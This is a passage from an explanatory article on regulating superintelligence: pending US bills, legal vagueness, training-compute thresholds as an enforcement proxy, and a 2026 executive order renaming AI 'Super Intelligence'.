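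Cappelletti reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that his group wants "a more measured approach". Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and both pairs of sponsors would then have to start again.

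### Banning something without a clear boundary

A common objection to these proposals is that a ban needs a clear boundary. In the United States, a vague ban could also fail in court, because judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people would have to guess what it forbids. This matters for the Sanders–Casar bill, which provides for up to 20 years in prison and what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and estimate its risk, and they kept reaching different answers.

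The same ruling accepted that laws may ask a jury to judge the risk of something a defendant actually did. If a company has already built an AI system, a court can look at the system's test results and hear from experts, even if the legal standard is vague. But if the offence is developing a system that doesn't exist yet, the court has to imagine what the project would have produced. The company could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was only building a better programming assistant.

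If lawmakers instead based a law on companies' stated aims, it would apply to Meta and Microsoft, which have announced that they want to build some form of superintelligence, but not to a rival doing the same research under another name.

Older treaties show that a ban is possible even when its boundary is unclear. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. Many of these chemicals also have peaceful uses, so the convention adds lists of specific chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Nuclear inspectors also act before a bomb exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. Some experts think that less would be enough, but inspectors can still apply the figure because they can weigh plutonium.

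### Computing power as a proxy

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a weight of plutonium is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets its limit at 10²⁶ operations, and MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴.

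Regulators can apply such a limit before a model exists, because a developer must plan a large training run in advance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of C operations on n such chips therefore takes about

C / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

With 1,000 chips, a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about a month. A run at the Hawley–Blumenthal limit of 10²⁶ would take the same chips about eight years. To finish it in three months, a company would need more than 30,000 chips, and a data centre of that size would be hard to hide.

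MIRI's limit is much harder to enforce, so its treaty would require countries to register any group of more than 16 such chips. Training a model up to the limit would take about five years on 16 chips. The limit is also very strict. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 20 times the limit.

Computation is an imperfect proxy because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. One estimate from before 2025 is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace continued, a run of fixed size would after t months be equivalent to one that was originally

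2^(t/8)

times as large. A run at MIRI's limit would then match one a hundred times larger after about four and a half years. By that time, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what had once taken 10²⁶. MIRI's treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research into more efficient methods as well. That would be much harder to police than chips, because a few people can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

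A limit on the size of a training run also doesn't account for what happens afterwards. A developer can give a finished model more time to reason, connect it to a bank account or run a million copies of it without changing the size of the training run. Karnofsky and Carlsmith worry about exactly these changes. The limit can also apply to harmless systems, such as a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

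Once a law uses computing power as its trigger, the definition of superintelligence matters less. Lawmakers can still use it to explain the law's purpose, which helps courts interpret the law and regulators decide when to change the limit. A vague definition may be good enough for this, and DeepMind's would work about as well as MIRI's. The definition of superintelligence would be a poor trigger by itself, because regulators could apply it only to a finished system and couldn't carry out the comparison even then.

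### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, less than a week after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" a different official meaning. Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), makes "Super Intelligence", or SI, the executive branch's term for artificial intelligence in general. Agencies must use it in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a passage of the order saying that agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies.

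Trump had proposed the name change a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The copy of the order that Trump posted online was also signed by six technology leaders, including Amodei and Musk.

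The order's stated reason for the new name is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This claim about ability is reasonable for the leading systems, but the order's definition covers far more than those systems. It adopts the U.S. Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*), which includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people have set.

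The government's definition of Super Intelligence doesn't compare the machine with anyone. A spam filter predicts whether an email is unwanted, so it would probably count. So would COMPAS, even though it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers. A system can therefore meet this definition while falling below every threshold in the technical literature, including the one for human-level AI.

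The order has limited legal force. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and that the order doesn't change which technologies federal law covers. But the firm expects the new term to spread into government purchasing and guidance, where it may not match the language of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, has said it is updating its communications.

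Usage changed gradually. Inside the Suits, a website that tracks public promises, found on 2 October that the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". Other agencies use both terms. Giella reports that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", yet half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

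The change makes public debate about superintelligence harder to follow. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the White House's renamed site, announces a national race for Super Intelligence alongside a competition for schoolchildren. When Trump said in November that President Xi of China was "all in to SI", he could have meant anything from chatbots to machines that outperform whole research fields. Anyone searching federal documents for policy on superintelligence in the older sense will now find policy on all AI. The confusion extends to earlier documents, since the White House fact sheet about the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026.

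The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence in federal law and to recommend whether to change the existing definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by then, and on 6 December Giella was still giving the borrowed definition. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order told him to send the proposal to the president but did not require him to publish it.

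Whatever he proposes, Congress would have to decide how broadly to define the term. If it kept the broad meaning and changed only the name, laws about ordinary software would refer to Super Intelligence, and a ban on "superintelligence" could seem to cover spam filters. If it reserved the term for systems that outperform people and then put it into existing AI laws, those laws might stop applying to most of the systems they were written for, including programs like COMPAS.

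Congress may reject the new term. According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in December that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for leading language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". That would restore something like the older meaning, but Congress would still have to decide how high the bar is. Until it does, any federal ban on superintelligence will need its own definition and a sentence explaining that it doesn't use the word as the executive branch does.
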